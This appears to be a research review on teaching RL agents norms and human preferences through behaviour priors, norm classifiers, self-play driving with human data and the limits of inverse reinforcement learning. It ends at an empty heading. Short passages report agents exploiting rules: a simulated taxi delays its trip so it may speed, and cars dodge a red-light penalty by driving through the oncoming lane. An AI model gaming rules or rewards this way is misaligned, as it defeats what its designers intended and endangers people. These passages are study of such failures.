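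Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, instead look for highly rewarding behaviour that an expert could have chosen but did not. The walkers' detour around the flowerbed is evidence of a norm, because cutting through would save them time. Staying behind the chain is not, since most of them would gain nothing by stepping over it. To draw this distinction, the designer has to know what reward each demonstrator was pursuing.

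Even then, the method typically forbids everything the expert did not do, Kim and colleagues warn. They narrow the constraints by combining demonstrations of several tasks. For instance, a kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. They tested this in simulated control tasks.

A designer who does not know the demonstrators' rewards can still judge cautiously whether a new policy is safe. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method by Lindner and colleagues that averages features of each demonstrator's behaviour, such as minutes spent and flowers crushed. It treats a new policy as safe only if the policy's averages are a weighted mix of the demonstrators' averages. A robot that crossed the park harmlessly but faster than every walker would fail this test.

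In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a work on agents that follow norms, Alcaraz (2026) raises the same difficulty with a method that infers obligations from observed behaviour. People who take an item from a shop regularly pay for it, and people going to the tenth floor regularly take the lift. Only paying is an obligation, but the behaviour alone does not show this.

### Norms from a children's comic

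Labels that mark wrong acts can separate them from acts that are only rare. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) took ready-made labels from *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. They argue that ordinary demonstrations are a poor way to teach someone what not to do, and the comic is full of such examples.

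They took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the characters' names with pronouns, and trained classifiers on half of them. The best classifier, based on the language model BERT, told proper from improper behaviour with 90.8% accuracy on the other half. A group of 20 people were 81.8% accurate.

The classifier did worse on other stories. On a 1920s catalogue of plots, it was right 74% of the time without further training. The precision and recall figures imply that about three quarters of those plot events belong to one class, so a program that always chose that class would have done as well. The classifier's correlation with the true labels was 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a little of what it had learned carried over. With some training on the new stories, its accuracy rose to 84%.

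*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) then used the classifier to guide agents in three text-based worlds. The classifier scored a written description of each available action. Some agents received their task reward multiplied by this score. Another agent used the score to re-rank the actions before choosing one.

In one environment, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery, and the shortest solution involves beating an informant and shooting the robbers. An agent trained on task reward alone learned this violent route. The agents trained with a multiplied reward almost always took a longer, peaceful route, and all of them still earned the full task reward.

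In a harder test, set in a post office, a clerk earns reward for stamping forms and loses the reward for one form each time it helps a customer. The agents with a multiplied reward hardly ever helped, probably because helping earns no task reward and zero multiplied by any score is still zero. The re-ranking agent helped much more often but reached only about 40% of the best task score. Its designers can adjust this balance by scaling the classifier's output, so they again have to choose a weight.

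The classifier was also sensitive to wording. Al Nahian and colleagues had 50 people write descriptions of the actions. With one of three sets of phrasings, the superhero mixed peaceful and violent acts. On average, the classifier rated annoying one's teammates 0.345 for proper and 0.218 for improper, close to its scores of 0.363 and 0.200 for helping them. Walking south scored worse than shooting the robbers. So the labels keep rare behaviour from being confused with wrong behaviour, but the classifier adds other errors. It also scores each sentence without context and reflects American norms. People can instead judge an agent's demonstrations directly, but this takes more human time.

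### Pac-Man without eating ghosts

In the milk task, a norm could often break a tie between actions with equal task reward. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, chose a norm that lowers the agent's score. In the video game Pac-Man, a player earns 10 points for each dot and 200 for eating a ghost, which the player can do for a short time after swallowing a special capsule. The demonstrations show a player who avoids eating ghosts.

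These demonstrations were artificial too. Noothigattu and colleagues trained a program with a penalty of 1,000 points for each ghost it ate, then made it act at random 3% of the time to imitate human error. From 100 demonstrations, inverse reinforcement learning recovered a strongly negative weight for eating ghosts. This was easier because the designers had already made "number of ghosts eaten" one of its four features.

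They then trained one policy on the inferred reward and another on the game score. The norm-following policy averaged 1,269 points and 0.03 ghosts per game, and the score-seeking policy averaged 1,676 points. A third component, the orchestrator, chooses which policy plays at each step. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight the orchestrator gives the inferred reward relative to the game score.

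The agent ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or less and almost none when it was above 0.22. At moderate values, the orchestrator used the norm-following policy while any ghost was edible and the score-seeking policy otherwise. This improves on applying the norm everywhere, since the agent played for points when no ghost was edible. An observer can also see which policy is active, whereas ethics shaping blends everything into one policy. But the orchestrator could find this pattern because its designers gave it the distance to the nearest edible ghost as an input. Setting λ slightly too low also removes nearly all the protection.

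### Following a norm without its reason

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, use philosophical work on norms to ask when a reinforcement learning agent's behaviour counts as moral. They distinguish a right act from a response that gets things right. Someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying gets things right, but someone who makes the same donation because most doctors have brown eyes does not.

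Under ethics shaping, the robot goes round the flowerbed because few people cross it, a reason that has little to do with the flowers. If a child is choking on the far side, the robot should drive straight across, but the penalty for crossing still applies. Knoks and Slavkovik also point out that a single reward number can represent only one kind of moral reason, while broken promises and physical harm seem to be reasons of different kinds. They favour designs that can explain a verdict by the reasons for and against it.

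Alcaraz describes agents that deliberately bring about exceptions to explicit rules, a problem that learned behaviour may avoid. For example, a tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is late could wait at a stop to pick up more passengers and then speed. In one experiment, a simulated taxi put off its trip until evening, when the rules let it drive fast. Alcaraz argues that agents trained on demonstrations should not do this if the demonstrators never did. Few tram drivers wait in order to speed later, so a behaviour prior would penalise that tactic. But Alcaraz also notes that people hold humans and machines to different moral standards, so even an accurate record of human conduct may be the wrong guide.

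Agents do seem to need something beyond the task reward to learn social norms. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) reports on two agents in a game between pedestrians and vehicles. The agent trained on task reward alone did not learn the social norms that help people coordinate, while the agent with extra reward terms for those norms did. But researchers wrote those terms by hand.

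Nobody has shown that learning norms from behaviour works better than writing them down. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed the field in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* and found that researchers mostly compare their agents with agents that have no ethics, in settings that few other teams use. In the milk and Pac-Man experiments, the norm was simple enough for the researchers to write into the program that generated the demonstrations. The argument for a behaviour prior is that it could carry norms that are harder to write down, but these experiments did not include any.

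## What happens when the prior comes from real people?

When the prior comes from real people, an agent with a very simple reward drives more like them and collides less often with recordings of them. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed evidence in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. When they trained simulated cars with a prior cloned from 30 minutes of human driving, at-fault collisions fell from 2.1% of test drives to 0.7%. Unlike the norms Wu and Lin programmed into their demonstrators, the habits in these recordings came from the drivers themselves.

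### Conventions that a reward leaves open

The cars learn by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. The copies improve as the agent does, so the practice gets harder without anyone designing harder exercises. In a game like chess, where one side wins and the other loses, skill gained this way also works against other opponents. It often fails with other partners in games that require coordination, because several ways of playing can work equally well as long as everyone uses the same one.

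In the cooperative card game Hanabi, for example, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Two copies of a program might settle on a code in which "red" means "throw away your oldest card". The code works between the copies, but a human partner who hears "red" will do something else. Agents trained by self-play have had similar trouble with people in Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances.

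Cornelisse and colleagues trace their method to three papers from 2022 on games of this kind. Jacob and colleagues added a KL penalty to search, in which a program looks ahead at possible moves before choosing one. The penalty kept the program close to a policy learned from human games and produced human-like play in several games. Bakhtin and colleagues, working on Diplomacy, and Hu and colleagues, working on Hanabi, applied the penalty during both search and learning, and their agents coordinated better with human partners.

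Drivers also have to coordinate, even though they have separate destinations. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, point out that nothing in self-play favors one side of the road over the other. Copies of the same policy may also drive closer together than people would find comfortable.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars by self-play, without human data, on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and the cars developed a safe way of passing each other that a local driver would not expect. The researchers staged 63 meetings between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line, timed so that the two would collide if neither adjusted. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the meetings. Hiding the stop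 lines changed the outcome of only one meeting.

### Training cars with 30 minutes of data

Cornelisse and colleagues used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains nine-second traffic scenes recorded by Waymo's vehicles. They built the prior only from the paths of the recording vehicles, which experts drove by hand. They left out the surrounding drivers because the sensors tracked them less precisely and their driving skill was unknown. The demonstrations therefore contain fewer flaws than ordinary traffic does.

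They cloned separate priors from about 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of this driving. The agent's reward was +1 for coming within two metres of its destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. It had no terms for lanes, speed, following distance or giving way. Training covered 20 billion 0.1-second steps, about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

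The KL penalty used the forward order, KL(π<sub>0</sub> ‖ π), which mainly penalises an agent for rarely doing what people often do. The prior received the car's destination as an input, so it did not steer the car towards another driver's destination. But the demonstrators and the agent had the same job, driving somewhere safely, so the experiment tests whether a prior can fill gaps in a reward and provides little evidence about whether norms carry over to a different job.

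The two main comparisons were the same self-play without a prior and SMART, an imitation model that learns to predict how vehicles move. Cornelisse and colleagues trained versions of SMART on small amounts of data and also tested a published version trained on the full dataset of 500,000 scenes, about 52 days of driving.

In the main test, each policy controlled one car in each of 10,000 new scenes while everyone else followed their recorded paths, whatever the car did. A drive was clean if the car reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

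| Training | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Clean drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no human data | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play, 10-minute prior | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play, 30-minute prior | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play, 3-hour prior | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play, 30-hour prior | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation, 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

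At-fault collisions fell sharply, but the other results were less favourable. With the 30-minute prior, the car left the road more than twice as often as it did without human data, and the share of clean drives hardly changed. With the 10-minute prior, the car had more collisions in total and fewer clean drives.

The definition of fault explains part of the difference. A collision counts as the car's fault if the other vehicle was in front of it and the car was moving towards that vehicle. Subtracting these from all collisions leaves a not-at-fault rate of 0.6% of drives without human data, 2.5% with the 10-minute prior and 1.3% with the 30-minute prior. The rate probably rises because the prior makes the car slower, and a recorded driver coming up behind cannot brake. A real driver usually would, so counting fault separately is reasonable. Still, the fall in all collisions, from 2.7% to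 2.0%, is much smaller than the headline figure.

The remaining at-fault collisions were also milder. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated how much each impact changed the car's velocity, a good predictor of injury. The average fell from 2.10 to 1.78 metres per second, and the maximum from 14.80 to 7.36. The share of collisions above 15 miles per hour, where serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The regularised car had only about 60 at-fault collisions, so 2.0% is about one collision, too few for a reliable percentage.

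The largest change was in pace, with the car taking 64 steps on average to finish with the prior, up from 38 steps (3.8 seconds) without human data. Its average distance ahead of or behind the recorded driver fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres, and its sideways distance from that driver's path fell from 2.4 to 1.3 metres. In videos, Cornelisse and colleagues saw the car keep larger gaps, cut in less and yield at intersections. These are the norms the reward leaves out. The researchers did not count how often the car followed them.

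Cornelisse and colleagues also tested the cars on 200 hard scenes in which the recording vehicle's path crossed many others. The at-fault collision rate was 4.9% without human data and between 2.1% and 2.8% with priors from 30 minutes or more of driving. The car with the 30-minute prior had a rate of 2.6%, practically the same as the 52-day imitation model's 2.7%, although the researchers write that their cars kept the same margins over the comparison models as before.

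The benefit was also less consistent when the other cars could react. In another test on the hard scenes, the other cars used a simple rule to keep their distance instead of replaying recorded driving. The at-fault collision rate was 3.8% without human data, 2.8% with the 30-minute prior and 3.6% with the 3-hour prior.

### Why a little data can be enough

On its own, the 30-minute prior completed only 37% of the test drives cleanly, while the agent trained with it completed 97%. The agent's competence comes mostly from the reward and the 63 years of practice. The prior mainly helps the agent select among ways of driving that earn the same reward.

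Even a weak penalty can keep an agent to human conventions. Actions with equal rewards keep the odds they have under the prior, however small β is, and this holds for both orders of the KL divergence. Suppose that passing an oncoming car on the right is as safe as passing on the left, and 99% of drivers in the recordings pass on the right. The best policy then also favours the right by 99 to 1. An agent can learn which side people use from a few examples, but it needs a great deal of practice to avoid rare accidents.

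Self-play probably amplifies this effect. Early in training, the copies behave almost at random, and neither side of the road is safer. Once the prior has moved most of them to the right, a car on the left starts to collide with them, so the reward also favors the human convention.

This account does not explain the slower pace, because the reward favours arriving sooner. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, reaching the destination is worth about 0.68 after 38 steps and 0.53 after 64, so the agent trained with the prior gave up roughly a quarter of the reward for arriving. The prior therefore restrained behaviour that the reward favoured, as it would also have to do to protect the flowerbed. Slower driving may have recovered some of the loss by preventing collisions.

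The method needs only 30 minutes of human driving data for the prior, but it needs far more recorded traffic for self-play. Self-play took its road layouts, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, or 125 hours of traffic. When Cornelisse and colleagues used only 10 scenes, the at-fault collision rate was 14% even with the 30-minute prior.

### How good the prior has to be

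Improving the prior seems to add little once it is good enough to indicate the usual conventions. Increasing the data from 30 minutes to 30 hours raised the prior's own rate of clean drives from 37% to 67%, but did not make the trained agent more realistic.

Realism here is the score on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which compares simulated movement with recordings on measures such as speed, distance to others and position on the road. Cornelisse and colleagues report scores of 0.680 for self-play without human data, 0.725 for self-play with the 30-minute prior and 0.755 for the 52-day imitation model.

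*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with a different kind of prior, a large traffic model that received the whole scene as input, while each agent received only its surroundings. The agents scored 0.741 for realism, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation model. With a small, weak prior that itself scored only 0.636, the agents still scored 0.732.

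Chang and colleagues also tried giving the agent a bonus of log π<sub>0</sub>(a | s) for each action, so that it earned more for actions the prior considered likely. Combined with a reward for reaching the destination, the bonus gave a realism score of 0.69, slightly below the 0.70 they measured without any human signal. A KL penalty in the reverse order gave 0.73. The algebra shows how the two differ:

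−KL(π ‖ π<sub>0</sub>) = Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a | s) log π<sub>0</sub>(a | s) + H(π),

where H(π) is the entropy of the agent's policy, a measure of how varied its choices are. The first term on the right is the average bonus. An agent trained on that term alone does best by always taking the single likeliest action, whereas real drivers in the same situation do different things. The entropy term preserves this variety.

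A prior can also contain mistakes. Cornelisse and Vinitsky ran an earlier and much smaller version of the experiment, with 30 minutes of data and a reward only for reaching the destination. When they replayed the recorded actions in their simulator, more than 12% of the cars left the road. The agents trained with a prior cloned from those actions left the road only 2–4% of the time.

On new scenes with recorded drivers, the prior reduced all collisions from 27.3% to 14.65%, but the agent left the road more often, at 9.25% instead of 7.0%. Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that this problem grew as they increased the penalty weight, which suggests that the agent was copying some of the mistakes in the demonstrations. The later experiment had the same side effect, even with far longer training.

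Training could correct this mistake because a car that leaves the road loses its chance of a reward. It is much less likely to correct a bad habit that the reward doesn't measure. If the recorded drivers follow too closely but rarely crash, for example, the KL penalty favours close following and the reward barely discourages it. Cornelisse and Vinitsky doubt whether the penalty can make up for missing reward terms.

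### Writing the norms into the reward instead

A policy can learn to drive safely in simulation without human data. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play in a simulator called GIGAFLOW, with no recordings of people driving. It beat the best earlier specialist systems on each of three driving benchmarks. In a long simulation where every car used cautious settings, cars averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents.

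The researchers' reward had nine terms, covering reaching goals, collisions, leaving the road, passenger comfort, lane position, forward progress, reversing, red lights and time taken. They gave each simulated driver its own random weights for these terms, so some were cautious and others reckless. They also made some drivers brake for no reason or fail to notice other cars, which taught the policy to cope with bad driving.

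Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward minimalistic, while Cornelisse and colleagues consider hand-designed rewards of this kind laborious and brittle. GIGAFLOW's handling of red lights supports the second view. Discounting makes agents favor sooner rewards, so the team kept red lights to ten seconds or less in training to avoid teaching careful drivers that running them was worthwhile. GIGAFLOW's realism score was 0.62, lower than any of the scores above, but it had never trained on Waymo's scenes.

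Sisask and colleagues found such a reward hard to write when they followed GIGAFLOW's approach in Tartu. They penalised cars for crossing a stop line at a red light, but each line covered only the lane entering the intersection. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car had avoided the line by driving through the oncoming lane. A better penalty can fix this, but giving way is harder because they have not found a general rule for deciding whether a car gave way at a stop line. They suggest learning it from human data.

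Their result may overstate the problem. Their networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, and GIGAFLOW's agents ran very few red lights under what they believe was a similar penalty. A behaviour prior would discourage the oncoming-lane trick if human drivers rarely use it, but the forward-order penalty that Cornelisse and colleagues chose only weakly discourages acts that are rare among drivers.

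Researchers who train without human data disagree about whether to add it. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that regularising towards recordings keeps self-play from exploring beyond the recorded behaviour. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also does without human driving paths, but expects the most capable real-world systems to combine self-play with human data, possibly through a KL penalty. Some of the disagreement is about aims. Departing from human habits makes sense if a car is meant to avoid accidents better than people do, but less sense if others must predict what it will do. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses self-play to adapt cars to cities where nobody has recorded any driving.

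### Adding human data after training

In *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) start with an agent that is good at its task but behaves in ways people find unnatural, and adjust it with a small set of recorded human play. They give the example of a game on slippery ground, where a beginner tries to avoid the pits, a speedrunner heads for the finish and an achievement hunter collects stars. A single game score cannot represent all three styles.

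They first train a model R to score short stretches of play, written τ. Each training example pairs a stretch of human play with a stretch of the agent's play, and the model learns to score the human one higher by minimising

−log σ(R(τ<sub>human</sub>) − R(τ<sub>agent</sub>)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) turns the difference in scores into a probability. They then adjust the scores to emphasise human behaviour that the agent has not yet learned. Finally, they shift the agent's reward gradually from the game score to the learned score, because a sudden switch made the agent lose skills it already had. Their method outperformed other ways of fine-tuning on 17 of 21 tasks, which included Atari games and simulated bodies learning to move.

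Liu and colleagues call the learned score a model of human preferences, but no player compared two stretches of play. The training procedure simply counts every human stretch as the winner. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the score that minimises this loss is, up to a constant,

R(τ) = log [p<sub>human</sub>(τ) / p<sub>agent</sub>(τ)],

where the two probabilities are how often people and the original agent produce that stretch of play. The score measures how typical something is of people compared with the agent.

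The learned score can also reward people's clumsiness. Suppose beginners slide out of control in 20% of stretches and the agent does so in 2%. All else being equal, an uncontrolled slide then adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the score, even though no beginner wants to slide. Ordinary behaviour priors also absorb mistakes, but the task reward remains in place to counteract them. Here the task reward gives way to the learned score as training goes on, so it does less to correct those mistakes.

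### Human-likeness and preference

The driving studies measured how closely cars resembled recorded drivers and how often they collided with those drivers. Neither measure directly shows whether the cars did what people wanted.

The realism score has problems even as a measure of good human driving. Chang and colleagues describe a scene where the recorded driver turned into a car park while their simulated car continued straight ahead. The simulated car stayed on the road and did nothing wrong, but it got a low score for its position on the map. When sensor errors make a recorded car appear to hit something, the score favours agents that repeat the collision. Cornelisse and colleagues found that the 52-day imitation model had the highest realism score but more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the car with the 30-minute prior.

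A low collision rate with recorded drivers does not prove good coordination either, because an agent can learn to handle recordings in particular. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some agents among recorded drivers instead of copies of themselves. These agents had at-fault collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of drives with recorded drivers, a lower rate than any self-play agent had in the main comparison, but they did worse when copies of themselves controlled every car. Cornelisse and Vinitsky write that only driving on real roads can truly show whether a car is compatible with human drivers. As a cheaper step, they suggest letting people drive alongside the agents in virtual reality.

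Compatibility would still not show what people prefer. The reward already penalised collisions, so a drop in collisions is poor evidence that the prior supplied a missing preference. The slower pace and larger gaps are better evidence, since they were not part of the reward. Many passengers would probably welcome them, but a passenger late for a train or a driver stuck behind the slower car might prefer the faster one. The recorded experts may also have driven at that pace because of company policy or habit. To find out what people prefer, researchers would have to ask passengers, nearby drivers and pedestrians to judge the same drives, and their answers might conflict.

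## How much does behaviour reveal about preferences?

Suppose nearly everyone who crosses the park walks around the same muddy patch, where the gardeners have just planted seedlings. People might do this to protect the flowers or to keep their shoes clean. If they are protecting the flowers, the delivery robot should go round too. If they only care about their shoes, and nobody minds if the seedlings are crushed, the robot can drive straight across, because mud does not damage its wheels.

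The behaviour prior is the same whether people care about the flowers or their shoes, so the robot crosses equally often in both cases. Its crossings do damage in the first case, and its detours waste time in the second.

Filming in a dry week could help, because people who care only about their shoes would then cut across. But this test works only if people act sensibly on what they want. Someone who still goes round may love flowers, or may not have noticed that the mud has dried. We can infer a preference from behaviour only by assuming something about how people turn preferences into actions.

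### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove how much depends on that assumption. They treat a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all the person's skills, habits and biases. They suppose that an observer must work out R from π. The observer already knows π for every possible situation, so more observation would add nothing.

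Nobody can infer a person's reward function from their behaviour without assuming something about the planner p, which turns reward functions into policies. For any reward function and any policy π, some planner turns that reward function into π, because a planner can output π whatever reward function it receives.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three explanations of this degenerate kind, all of which fit the behaviour perfectly:

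- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner ignores it and outputs π. The walkers want nothing and go round the patch by reflex.
- The reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The walkers want each step for its own sake.
- The reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. The walkers hate every step they take, and take it for that reason.

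A robot would behave very differently depending on which of these rewards it adopted. With the zero reward, it would have no reason to prefer any action. With a reward for every observed action, it would copy people exactly, as in behaviour cloning. With a penalty for every observed action, it would do anything except what people do.

A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. For example, someone who loves flowers and plans well acts just like someone who hates flowers and always chooses the actions that serve their preferences worst.

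This uncertainty can lead to high regret. A policy's regret is the reward an agent misses by following it instead of the best policy for R. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. This is because a policy's regrets under R and −R add up to the gap between the best and worst policies for R, so at least one of them is half that gap or more. Suppose that going round is worth 1 and crossing −1, or the reverse. A robot that always goes round has a regret of either 0 or 2. One that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 in both cases, and no policy can guarantee less.

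### Why simpler explanations do not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Any explanation that fits the walkers' behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The three degenerate explanations add only a few lines to that description, so they are among the simplest available.

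A sensible explanation of someone's behaviour has to specify how people go wrong, and by how much. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of a shopper's behaviour would need to include such details. It would also need a standard of rationality, and people disagree about what that should be. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that sensible explanations are probably more complex than degenerate ones.

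Parts of this argument are less certain than the proof that any reward fits any behaviour. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right explanation is a single character. The claim that sensible explanations are complex is a conjecture supported by examples. Even if it were false, simplicity would not identify the right explanation. Turning an explanation into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so the flower lover who plans well and the flower hater who plans badly are about equally simple.

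Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves degenerate explanations among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three on the list, but probably not mixtures of them.

### Assumptions that break the tie

People judge one another's preferences all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions that don't come from observation. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives some examples, including that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not enjoying it, and that moral values matter more than tastes. Such assumptions seem too obvious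 to state, and Gorman and Armstrong doubt that programmers could list them all.

A few assumptions may be enough for a narrow task. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, start by assuming that a person plans the same way in similar situations. That excludes planners that change arbitrarily from one park to the next, but not the flower hater who always plans badly. To rule out the flower hater, they add either the assumption that the person is close to rational or the assumption that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

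Another source of evidence is how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and he has been betting confidently. She stays in. Perhaps she wants to win money and judges her chances by the cards. Or perhaps she wants Bob to win, to flatter him, and judges his hand by his confidence. These goals are opposites, yet both explain her choice. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could check whether it bases its decision on the cards or on Bob's manner. But the engineer would also have to know that a variable called "cards" represents cards, and it is much harder to establish such things for a human brain.

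Models trained on large amounts of human writing may supply many normative assumptions at once. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, recalls worrying that a robot told to clean a room would fail to spare a house of cards. By 2024, the language model Gemini could produce the answer that the owner probably cares about it. According to Dragan, the remaining difficulty is turning such knowledge into the goal that engineers train a system to pursue. In one example, a model rejected a plan to make people falsely believe they were happy when asked to answer yes or no and explain, but accepted it when asked only for yes or no. Knowledge from text also reflects its writers' assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

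### When a robot needs the reason

A behaviour prior only has to predict what people do, so it doesn't require separating the reward from the planner. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) draw a similar distinction between two uses of an inferred reward. Engineers who only want to imitate someone can use a reward that is wrong about the person's intentions, as long as it produces the right behaviour, but those who want to know what the person prefers need the reward itself to be correct.

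Imitating people without inferring their preferences is sensible as long as the robot's abilities and task are close to a walker's. If the robot copies a detour that people make to protect their shoes, it arrives a few seconds later. A robot that inferred the wrong reward and pursued it well could seek out the flowerbeds.

Human behaviour is a less reliable guide when the robot's actions have different effects from people's, or when it can do things they can't. People walk across the lawn because their feet do it no harm, so the prior favours crossing it, but a heavy robot would leave ruts. A drone could fly over the seedlings, which people on foot can't do, and the film contains no direct evidence of whether people would mind. In both cases the designer needs to know what people were trying to protect.

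Skalse and Abate explain that even with a correct model of the person, the inferred reward for events that cannot happen in the observed setting can take any value. Suppose a film shows people in a park walking around a patch of seedlings. If nobody in the park can fly, a reward of 100 for flying over the seedlings fits the film as well as a reward of −100. The designer has to add an assumption, such as that people care about the state of the plants and not about how anyone travels. The observer can also be wrong about which options people had. Someone who overlooks a wire fence around the patch may conclude that people avoid it because they love flowers.

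*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) describes the same trade-off. Engineers infer a reward so that they can use the agent in new settings, but these are also where errors in the reward can do the most harm, because some new settings greatly magnify small errors.

### Modelling people's mistakes

Researchers in reward inference usually assume that people are noisily rational. The probability that a person takes action a in state s is proportional to exp(αQ(s, a)), where Q is the action's total value to the person and α sets how reliably they choose the better action. At α = 0 they choose at random, and as α grows they approach perfect rationality.

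Under this assumption, a 95% rate of going round gives αD = log 19, or about 2.9, where D is how much better going round is for the walkers. We can infer only the product αD from the film, so attentive walkers who care a little can behave the same way as distracted walkers who care a lot. This ambiguity doesn't affect which option ranks higher, but it matters for a robot that has to weigh harm to the flowers against time.

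Noisy rationality also doesn't account for systematic mistakes. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A noisily rational model cannot distinguish underestimating the work from wanting to finish late. Assuming the wrong bias can be just as misleading. If the model assumes that the student overvalues immediate pleasures, it may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a system trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

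Evans and colleagues built specific biases into the planner. Their simulated people can discount hyperbolically, dividing a reward's value by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. Such a person may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Alice, who gives in at the donut shop, does not foresee this reversal. Another character, Beth, foresees it and takes a longer route to the vegetarian café to avoid the shop.

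Beth's walk has other explanations. If the noodle shop is closed, she may have set out for noodles without knowing this and settled for the café. Evans and colleagues' model assigns a probability to each of several such explanations. The researchers also asked 40 people to explain the walk, and the people's three most likely explanations matched the model's.

People agreed less about which place someone prefers. Evans and colleagues showed 50 people the three outings of the diner who chose donuts twice, and 54% inferred that the diner preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so the group may have been evenly split. Even if people share normative assumptions, those assumptions do not always give a clear answer.

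Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases instead of choosing them in advance. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around small grids with rewards or penalties on some squares. Some demonstrators made no errors, and others were shortsighted, impatient, overconfident, underconfident or random to some degree. A neural network modelled how the demonstrators planned, and an algorithm adjusted the network, the inferred rewards or both until they reproduced the demonstrators' behaviour. The researchers then measured how much of the available reward an agent would earn by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards. They also tested how well the network and the inferred rewards together predicted the demonstrators' moves after the walls changed.

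| Assumption about the demonstrator | Share of available reward earned, average | Correct predictions for an error-free demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Makes random errors | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Unknown errors, but known rewards in some tasks | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Unknown errors, but close to rational | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Unknown errors, no further assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

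The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. With no further assumption, the algorithm predicted behaviour best but learned almost nothing useful about the reward. The network and the reward fitted each other, but the reward was nearly useless to any other planner. Engineers also aim for good prediction when they fit a behaviour prior, so an accurate prior is not evidence that anyone has understood the people whose behaviour it predicts.

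The middle rows show that modest assumptions can be enough to recover most of the reward. But the neural network was an imprecise planner. When the demonstrator made no errors, replacing the network with an exact planner raised the share of reward recovered from about 87% to 98.1%. The exact planner recovered only 8.7% when the demonstrator made random errors that the planner did not account for. Shah and colleagues recommend an approach between fixed assumptions and pure learning.

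### When the model of a person is slightly wrong

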